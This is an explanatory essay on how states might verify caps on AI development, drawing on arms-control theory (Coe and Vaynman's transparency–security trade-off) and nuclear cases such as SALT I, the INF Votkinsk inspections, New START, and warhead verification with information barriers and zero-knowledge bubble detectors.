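# Verifying Limits on AI: Hardware Counts and the Secrecy of Algorithms

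## Why can an inspection harm the state that is inspected?

In arms control, verification means that each party to an agreement checks whether the others are keeping to it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos from satellites, and international inspectors still visit nuclear plants to account for the material inside. Researchers have begun to work out how states might do something similar for artificial intelligence. The agreements they have in mind would set a cap, or upper limit, on some quantity in AI development, such as the number of chips a state owns or the amount of computing that goes into one model.

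Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Each has large data centres, some owned by private companies and some doing work for the military. Each is willing to stay under the cap only if the other does, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. Each therefore has to convince the other that it is complying, and the obvious way is to let the other side's inspectors in. But inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is within the cap will probably learn other things there too.

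The case is hypothetical, because neither of the agreements that the United States and China reached in late 2026 sets a cap on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

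### What a cap could limit

Making a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes chips, data and know-how. The chips are specialised processors that sit in data centres by the tens of thousands. Engineers call the chips' work compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The data are text, images, computer code and other material the model learns from. The know-how consists of the architecture and the training recipe. The architecture is the model's design, which covers its layers of calculation, their sizes and how they connect. The training recipe is how to train that design, including the data mix, the settings, the code and the order of the steps.

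During training, the code feeds the model a piece of data, measures the error in its output and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next attempt slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, these numbers, called weights, are the product of training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Someone who has only the recipe must still find the chips and pay for the training run, though a good recipe lets them achieve more with the same chips and money.

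*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a long report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, sorts the inputs into compute, data and algorithms, and divides a model's life into training, fine-tuning (a further round that shapes its behaviour) and inference (putting it to work). A cap could apply almost anywhere along that line. It could limit:

- how many advanced chips a state may own;
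- how much compute may go into one training run, or how large the model may be;
- which data or training methods a developer may use;
- what the finished model is able to do, as measured by tests;
- how much, or for what purposes, anyone may run it.

Compute is the popular choice of what to limit, partly because there is no better option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threshold on training compute but acknowledges that this is a proxy. Ideally an agreement would restrict dangerous development directly, but the science of AI safety is too immature to define which development is dangerous. The choice also affects secrecy, because an inspector can count chips without opening any files but can hardly judge a model's capabilities without running it.

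Complying with any of these caps means not doing something, which is awkward to prove. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove it lacks one, it has to let the other side look everywhere the capability might be. The inspected state is therefore always under pressure to allow more access.

### The floor under monitoring

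In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analyze how that access can harm the inspected state. They begin by asking why rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, some 2.2% of everything it produced. Two rivals that arm against each other could in principle negotiate the same outcome and keep the money.

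Information that proves a state is complying with an arms agreement may also help its rival. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they use it to explain why states refuse to give inspectors enough access. The usual explanation for why rivals fail to agree on arms limits is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state's arming, unlike its resolve, is not inherently hard to observe. If states opened their territory to inspectors, any cheating would be caught at once and neither side would need to trust the other.

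Their model has two states bargaining, period after period, over some disputed stakes. One of them (the monitor) proposes how to divide the stakes. The other (the inspected state) chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the division, and whether to invest secretly in arms. The quantities are these:

- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one.
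- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds. Success becomes obvious to everyone immediately.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects a period of secret arming that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what a period of arming costs.
- W is what conflict would be worth to the inspected state once it has its new arms.
- V is what the inspected state gets if the monitor catches and punishes it.
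- S is the surplus, the value a deal saves by sparing both sides the punishment outcome, which may be war, an arms race or a return to uneasy rivalry.

A deal that deters cheating exists when

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right-hand side is the inspected state's incentive to arm. Arming costs k now and, with probability λ, raises the state's value from V to W next period. The left-hand side is what the state could lose by arming. The monitor can reward compliance with at most the surplus S, since it would do better to abandon the deal than to give away more. It withdraws the reward if arming succeeds, which happens with probability λ, or if arming fails and the monitor notices, which happens with probability τ(1−λ).

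The condition above follows from requiring that complying be worth at least as much as cheating. An inspected state that complies can expect at most V + S from the next period on. One that cheats loses k and then gets W with probability λ. If it does not get W, it gets V if the monitor notices the cheating and V + S if the monitor does not.

As an invented example, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 10. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.85. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. For the loss to outweigh the temptation, τ must be at least 0.66/1.71, or about 0.39, which means that monitoring has to catch a period of cheating roughly two times in five.

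That standard is low, which helps explain how arms control can work without perfect inspectors. But if secret arming succeeds twice as often, so that λ = 0.2, and the other numbers stay the same, the required τ rises to about 0.93. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that the more proficient a state is in nuclear weapons technology, the more closely others must watch it. A limit of a hundred warheads also needs less watching than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs change much less when everyone already has a hundred.

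The two sides can make a deal while the inspected state stays closed if satellites, spies and newspapers already raise τ above the minimum needed. Otherwise, the inspected state has to open up.

### The ceiling

If opening up revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. Even with perfect monitoring, the monitor would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race.

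This surprising result assumes that each period is short, so that a state cannot arm much before the monitor reacts. That assumption may not hold for AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a US–Chinese agreement on training runs. Daley observes that if a regime discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning.

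Real inspections reveal more than compliance. An inspector may learn where a base is weakly defended or how few spare parts are in the warehouse, and with that knowledge the monitor would do better in a war or an arms race. Call M the value the monitor could get by turning on the inspected state while it is open. The inspected state has an exit of its own: it can shut its doors and then arm. A deal must give each of them at least what its exit is worth, and there is only so much value to share. If the stakes are worth 1 per period, they are worth 1/(1−δ) over all periods together, and the second condition is

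1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

The first term, 1, is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided by the time either can leave. The other two terms are what the monitor and the inspected state would each get by leaving. More revealing inspections raise the monitor's term, M, and if they reveal enough, the sum exceeds the limit.

To continue the invented example, let W = 15 and V = 5, and let conflict be worth 13 to the monitor when its rival is closed. The total value is 1/0.05 = 20, which leaves the surplus of 2 used above. Under the second condition, M, the value of conflict to the monitor, can rise from 13 to about 14.1 before the deal fails. If inspections that catch cheating 30% of the time already reveal enough to raise M that far, then security allows a τ of only 0.3, while deterrence requires 0.39. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions,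 so the states make no deal, although both would have preferred one.

This calculation assumes that the punishment values, and therefore S and V, stay the same when the inspected state opens up. In Coe and Vaynman's full version, they can change. A monitor that would fare better in a fight must get more from the deal to stay in it, which leaves less to reward compliance. If openness reduced the surplus to 1.4 and increased W − V to 10.5, the floor in the example would rise from 0.39 to 0.64. The simple calculation therefore overstates the prospects for a deal here, because inspections can raise the floor as well as run into the ceiling.

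In the two-state case at the start, both sides arm and both inspect. Coe and Vaynman cover this case in an online appendix and get much the same result, except that a severe trade-off for either state is enough to rule out a deal.

### Iraq, battleships and the Cold War

Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases, because it turned out to have little of what the inspectors were looking for. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, nearly always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to want to see the palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam also slept there. The Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing weapons programmes and for keeping him alive.

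Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Washington mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse, and that the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war attributes a lot to one mechanism, but it is hard to explain otherwise why Iraq kept inspectors out of the particular places it did.

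An inspection may harm a state by revealing its weakness, as Britain feared between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it could learn of new ones without inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors on the spot, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production and discharged conscripts were still trained soldiers. Britain refused such inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard" it would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

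In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. The superpowers later signed mostly agreements that satellites could check, such as the SALT I limits on missile launchers. They accepted inspectors for the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles once they had narrowed what those inspectors could see.

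Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure shows how large the cases are but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and three settings are a small sample.

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to verify it, and that the great powers were not open to one at the time of writing. Coe and Vaynman reply in effect that domestic quarrels over arms control are bitter only because verification does so much harm to security. If inspections were harmless, they argue, each side could agree to whatever its most suspicious faction demanded. That seems too strong for AI. As Daley notes, a state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the race has little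 reason to accept limits, and no inspection technique will give it one. The trade-off between verification and security can therefore explain failures to agree mainly among states that want a deal.

### Secrets next door

The severity of the trade-off depends on how much inspectors must see to reach a given τ, and on what else they could see in the process. Coe and Vaynman call a secret "colocated" with the limited item if monitoring the item might expose the secret. For example, Saddam's sleeping arrangements were colocated with possible weapons sites.

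To verify a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are few, large and slow. To verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they have to visit any military base where someone might test explosives, and such bases are full of other secrets. The same inspection also harms some states more than others. Inspectors may discover a great deal if the army runs the sites and also keeps the government in power, but they have less to discover if civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the economy and the army. A neutral body that saw everything and reported only whether the state had complied would remove the problem, provided both sides believed that nobody had infiltrated it.

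States have some choice over whether their AI facilities share a site with sensitive equipment, such as cutting-edge military hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises keeping the two apart, so that inspections remain possible later without revealing much. This separation would not protect secrets inside the data centre's own computers.

Vaynman has since argued that those secrets make most AI agreements unattainable. In a chapter with Tristan Volpe in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman contrasts AI with nuclear power. Inspectors at a power plant learn little about the host's conventional forces, because nuclear technology is a separate niche. The civilian economy and the military both use AI widely, often in identical form, so inspectors would need access to internal systems and code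 and could learn the state's algorithms, its training data and how it uses its models. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the harm to security inevitably outweighs the benefits. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic and predicts workable compromises for most of the agreements it examines.

Much of this disagreement is about what the inspector needs to see, which depends on the cap. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism fits a rule about a model's purpose or capabilities better than it fits a limit on the number of chips. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere in between. They are physical installations that need power and cooling, much like a factory, but a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A monitor checking that a training run stayed under its limit might ask about the stock of chips, how they connect,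 how busy they are, the traffic between them and the workload itself. It could then learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Some of that would help an enemy in a war, and some would help a competitor build a better model. Negotiators would have to work out which secrets an inspector might learn while checking each proposed cap.

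## Why did counting missiles reveal so little about how they were built?

Missile treaties are the usual evidence that rivals can check on each other and still keep their secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces for most of the period from 1972 to 2026. Neither had to show the other how to build a missile, because most of what they limited was visible from outside.

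### Silos from orbit

In an earlier attempt in 1964, the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current numbers, with inspectors to check, but the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show from the archives that American officials were privately uneasy too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. Another obstacle was that the Soviets had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have kept them behind.

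Eight years later the two sides signed SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), which did not require inspectors. Spy satellites had made this possible, but they could reliably photograph only launchers (the silos and submarines that missiles are fired from), not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators switched to limiting launchers.

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed silos for intercontinental missiles. That left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side would check the other by "national technical means",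 its own satellites and other sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide anything from them, but neither had to change how it already built and overhauled its weapons.

Each country could modernise or replace the missiles in its silos largely as it chose. The closest thing to a design rule was an understanding that silos would not grow by more than 10–15%, which limited the size of the missiles only indirectly. The Americans also wanted an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile and a ban on mobile launchers, but got neither.

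SALT I kept missile designs secret partly by not limiting them, which made the count less meaningful. A silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or several, and the United States was already fitting several warheads to some of its missiles. A cap on AI hardware would have a similar weakness, since better algorithms can do more with the same chips.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

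Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers, which could move at night. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846.

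The United States at first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of almost any site connected with missiles. This carried little risk while the Soviets were certain to refuse, and Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself. In 1987, the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing. The chief Soviet negotiator even complained that the US plan would take inspectors only to the factory gates, when the Soviets were willing to let them inside.

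The US inspection proposal would have let Soviet inspectors into American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Time reported in 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" plan because it would have entitled the Soviets to inspect a breakfast cereal plant. That August, US negotiators eased their demands.

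The White House explained that strict inspections had become less necessary because the Soviets had agreed to give up all their intermediate-range missiles worldwide, which would leave no legal stock in which to hide an illegal missile. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave another reason in a speech preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles, but said they could not test them, train crews or maintain bases without the United States noticing, and that an untested missile with an untrained crew was not much of a threat.

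One difficult site remained. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. However, the second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, according to the official inspection history in FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The whole procedure relied on those 20 centimetres:

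1. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not go in.
2. When a wagon big enough to hold a banned missile came out, they measured it.
3. If it held a missile above a certain length, they could pull the wagon through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that FAS describes as measuring the length and diameter of the second stage.
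4. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened, in case someone had put an SS-20 into an SS-25's canister.

The Soviets had a similar post outside a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Their engineers could have learned far more inside the plant than from measuring and weighing the vehicles that left it.

Even so, CargoScan caused a dispute. The two sides had agreed on what it could measure, but they still had to agree on what it could record, because an X-ray machine can record more than two dimensions. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to several aspects of its operation, including the storage of data on magnetic tape. In March they let three missiles leave without a scan, although inspectors looked inside one of the canisters. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk, and by the end of the month the machine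 was running with some technical changes, according to FAS. The Soviets later complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the agreement allowed.

Better equipment, such as the sensor, made inspection less revealing, but the Soviets also let inspectors in because they had decided they had less to fear. By 1986 Soviet political leaders had begun to suspect that the military was hiding incompetence more than secrets. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces that August, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe, but the politicians overruled him.

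### Counting warheads under covers

START, signed in 1991, and New START, which took effect in 2011, limited warheads as well as launchers, so inspectors had to get closer to the weapons. Under both treaties, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and bases, with technical data, and sent notices when the facts changed. New START also required a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, on every missile and heavy bomber. If an inspector found a missile whose number was missing from the list or listed for another base, the list was wrong. Inspectors could therefore test the entire list by visiting a few of the bases on it.

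To keep counting simple, START counted every missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that in July 2009 the American total under these rules was over 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which required closer inspection.

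At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover each warhead before the inspectors saw the missile's front end. The covers hid the warheads' shape and surface but not their number. If the hosts declared an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could also use a radiation detector to confirm it.

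This kind of sampling can be effective. Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner has declared. Ten inspections, each of a randomly chosen missile, will find at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The inspected state is therefore more likely than not to be caught, even though it opens only ten missiles.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, the official tally, lists 14 U.S. inspections and 12 Russian ones by October 2012, about eight months into the treaty's second year.

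### When the limit was on performance

Exchanging missile test data revealed much more than counting missiles did. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to the ground, including its acceleration, how its engines behave and when its stages separate. Engineers use this data, called telemetry, to find out how well their design works, and a rival who receives it can do the same.

START generally required each side to broadcast this data unencrypted and to hand over recordings with the information needed to interpret them. It did so because it capped throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can lift, which does not show in a photograph or a count. Analysts can estimate throw-weight from the missile's acceleration, and its manoeuvres late in the flight indicate how many warheads it can release. New START did not cap throw-weight, and under it the two sides exchanged data on at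 most five launches a year.

Telemetry reveals what a weapon can do, which its owner would normally keep secret, but not how to build it. An engineer who knows how hard a motor pushes still doesn't know how to make its fuel. START required the two sides to share telemetry because one of the treaty's limits, on throw-weight, restricted performance. A cap on what an AI model can do would be closer to that limit than to a count of silos.

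None of these checks is still running. Inspections under New START were suspended from August 2022, and the United States later withheld its data updates, notices and telemetry in response to Russia's suspension of the treaty (NTI, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their strategic weapons (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

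### Would AI be as easy to count?

Launchers were easy to count because they were large and took a long time to build, and missile silos were easy to identify once satellites had photographed their construction. A planner who knew how many missiles the other side had, and roughly how many warheads each could carry, knew a good deal about the damage they could do without knowing how the engines worked.

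A large data centre is also hard to hide and slow to build, but it may look the same whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. In that respect it is more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s, which could switch from airliners to bombers. Counting chips also reveals less than counting missiles, because the number of chips limits how much computation a state can do but does not show whether the state has used them for one very large training run or many small jobs.

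Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles does not apply well to AI either. The Soviets could not have tested a secret missile force without launching something, but a developer can test a secret model on computers inside a building and copy it as easily as any other file.

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. For example, a detector distinguished SS-20 from SS-25 missiles by the neutrons their warheads emitted. They know of nothing comparable that would reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. That is a serious problem for rules about how a model behaves, but less so for a limit on hardware, because chips, buildings and power lines are physical objects,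 like missiles.

Fujimoto and Benz also warn that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the INF Treaty took about six. Missile silos changed little during the talks, but a computing threshold that identified the most advanced AI models when talks opened might be far too high or too low by the time anyone signed.

### The limits nobody agreed to

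The missile treaties are also a biased sample. Negotiators looked for things they could count without exposing much, and limited those. When they found no safe way to count something, they usually left it out of the treaties. The surviving agreements therefore don't show that nuclear verification in general kept secrets safe.

In SALT I, the two sides replaced a limit on missiles with a limit on launchers and put off the question of mobile launchers. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Underground tests can look like earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Soviets thought compulsory inspections would amount to espionage.

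The INF Treaty is the best evidence against a purely pessimistic reading. Its negotiators devised a way to check something satellites could not count, and both sides could accept it. But they could rely on a physical difference of 20 centimetres, and because the treaty banned the missiles entirely, finding a single one would prove a violation.

The interwar naval treaties fit the same pattern. The Washington and London treaties limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, but had no inspectors. Spies and newspapers could not detect a ship slightly over its permitted weight, but the British Admiralty was content because a large excess would be noticeable. Coe and Vaynman find that the treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade while countries continued to arm in other ways.

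Like Britain, the United States was reluctant to allow the inspections that limits on armies and aircraft would have required. It worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Yet inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War, as even the French admitted. The Allies closely supervised Germany's disarmament, which included telling civil from military aviation. Germany had accepted the inspectors because it had lost the war.

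## What did inspectors do when the design itself had to be protected?

The missile treaties left alone the most secret part of the weapon, the warhead. Taylor (1989) noted in *Verified elimination of nuclear warheads* that the INF Treaty let each side take the warheads off its missiles and keep them. Yan and Glaser (2015) point out in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a treaty limiting all warheads, including those in storage, would need inspectors to examine them one at a time. The owner would then have to show that an object in a sealed container was a real warhead, and the best evidence for that is its design. An AI developer that has to prove something about a model without revealing how it works faces much the same problem.

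### Forty real weapons and thirty-two fakes

In the 1960s the United States offered to turn 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same with 40,000. Each country would get the uranium by dismantling weapons under inspection. American officials wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn before letting them near a warhead, so they rehearsed the inspection at four of their own weapons plants from June to October 1967. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the declassified final report on this rehearsal, Field Test FT-34.

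The inspectors, nearly all serving military officers, examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, then followed the parts through burning, smelting and chemical analysis. One fake was a practice bomb with a small plutonium ball hung in foam plastic. Another was an artillery shell containing a uranium bar, half of it the wrong isotope. The planners expected a third fake to be detected only by X-rays, and a fourth, made from the warhead section of an anti-aircraft missile, to fool everyone. Teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before, while classification specialists recorded every secret that was exposed.

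| What inspectors could do with a weapon | Classified items exposed | Fakes recognised | Items a purpose-built site would expose (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at, measure and weigh the outside | 34 | 3% | 1 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 40% | 3 |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 60 | 53% | 5 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 112 | 62% | 59 |

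The counts of exposed items include repeats, because inspectors could learn the same fact at more than one plant. Without repeats, there were 33 secrets at the lowest level and 60 at the highest.

Inspectors at the lowest level were mostly guessing. The rules made them look slightly worse than they were, because inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to doubt it. But even the teams with X-rays missed more than a third of the fakes. Secrets also leaked from unexpected places. Empty, unclassified shipping containers revealed the dimensions of the plutonium cores they were made to hold. The length of an antenna revealed the frequency of a bomb's radar. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a workshop that staff had already cleaned, and analyzing the speck revealed another secret.

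Much of this was avoidable, and the plants had made no attempt to hide anything. The agency estimated that a purpose-built site with standard tools, masked weapon surfaces and blended uranium would expose only one secret at the lowest level, but still 59 at the highest. Such a site keeps inspectors from learning things by accident, but it offers little protection against X-rays, because an image that reveals a fake also shows the design.

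The third level exposed five secrets and caught about half the fakes, but this is a worse trade-off than it appears. Extra inspections would not improve the odds of detection as they do when inspectors choose missiles at random, because a fake that gets past a radiation detector once will probably get past it every time. A state that wanted to cheat would test its fakes first and build only the kind that passed.

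Inspectors also did badly in the laboratory, catching only seven of the 187 steps that plant staff tampered with in the analysis of uranium and plutonium samples. They caught most of those seven by luck, when equipment broke down or a technician mentioned a changed part in front of them. Three professional scientists from one of the plants faced 12 of the tampered steps and caught none. Weighing everything that went in and came out was no substitute for reliable analysis. In one batch the records were off by 800 pounds, which was only 3% of the batch but equal to nearly all the fissile material in it.

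The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. It tested complete access only on paper, by giving five teams of specialists full information about every weapon. The teams identified all the weapons correctly, though some would say only that they were 99% sure the real ones would explode at full strength. Outside experts judged that complete access would be more than four times as valuable to a foreign power as the X-rays.

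### A box that sees the secret and lights a lamp

Inspectors could not see enough to do their job without also learning secret details of the design, so engineers tried having a machine examine the sensitive information instead. The machine, called an information barrier, takes a sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

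The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in its classified shapes. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), describes a system that measured neutrons and gamma rays to check a few agreed attributes. One was whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, meaning at least 93% plutonium-239. The IAEA wanted its inspectors to learn enough for a credible, independent check without learning anything classified. Shea wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the parties had not yet made a legal commitment, and the work ended in 2002 without one.

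Attributes are also easy to satisfy. A plain lump of plutonium of the right grade and weight would pass, even if it had never been in a bomb. Template comparison is a stricter test, in which the machine first measures a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, then checks whether each later item gives the same measurement. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American template system that reduces the gamma rays from an object to 16 numbers. Its predecessor has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores in their containers since 1994 at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, though there the United States is checking its own stock with its own machine.

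When the two sides are rivals, each has reason to distrust the box. The host has to believe that it has no hidden memory or transmitter that could carry off the measurement, and the inspector has to believe that it has no hidden switch that lets the host turn the light green at will. The obvious ways of reassuring one side alarm the other, because if the inspector takes the box home to examine it, the secret may go too, and if the box stays with the host, the host has time to tamper with it.

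Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that the barrier shifts the verification problem from the warhead to the barrier's own hardware. A modern chip contains millions of components, far too small for X-ray imaging to pick out, so nobody can confirm by looking that it does only what its designer claims. One way around this is to use chips made before anyone had a reason to sabotage them. In *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) proposed a detector that would use the 6502, a 1970s processor, and keep its secret data on punched cards.

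### Counting bubbles

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a way to verify warheads without the box. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that two objects are the same. If the equipment never records the secret measurement, no box is needed to hide it.

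The detectors are tubes of tiny superheated droplets. When a neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay where they are until someone counts them. There are no electronics to rig. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

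1. The inspector chooses a deployed missile at random, and a warhead from it becomes the reference. A state is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it may have to fire. The reference and the item under test both go into sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is the count a detector would record if nothing stood in the neutron beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to be measured.
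4. The host, working alone, calculates how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. Call this N_exp. The host then preloads each detector with N_max − N_exp bubbles and covers it so that the inspector cannot see them.
5. The host offers the detectors in pairs, and the inspector decides which of each pair goes behind the reference and which behind the test item.
6. The beam irradiates both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector ends up at about N_max.

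Suppose N_max is 1,000, and a genuine warhead would produce 300 bubbles at one position and 800 at another. The host preloads 700 bubbles in the first detector and 200 in the second. Both detectors finish at about 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted before the beam was switched on.

The preload also has to be slightly random. Neutron counts vary randomly, with a variance equal to their average. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles into the first detector every time, only the other 300 would vary, and an inspector who saw enough repeats could work out the 300 from the scatter. So the host lets the preload vary in the same way, around an average of 700. The total then has an average and a variance of 1,000, however it is split between preload and measurement.

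A host with a fake warhead could preload the detectors to match it, but the inspector might put those detectors behind the reference warhead, where they would give the wrong count. If one detector of each pair is preloaded for the fake and the other for the reference, the host has an even chance of passing one round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

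In simulations, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead ones. Readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the swap more than 99% of the time, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine items. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested the method on real objects, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood. The bubble counts clearly showed when someone had swapped the pattern from left to right or had added or removed a steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a borderline result that chance alone would produce about once in 77 tries.

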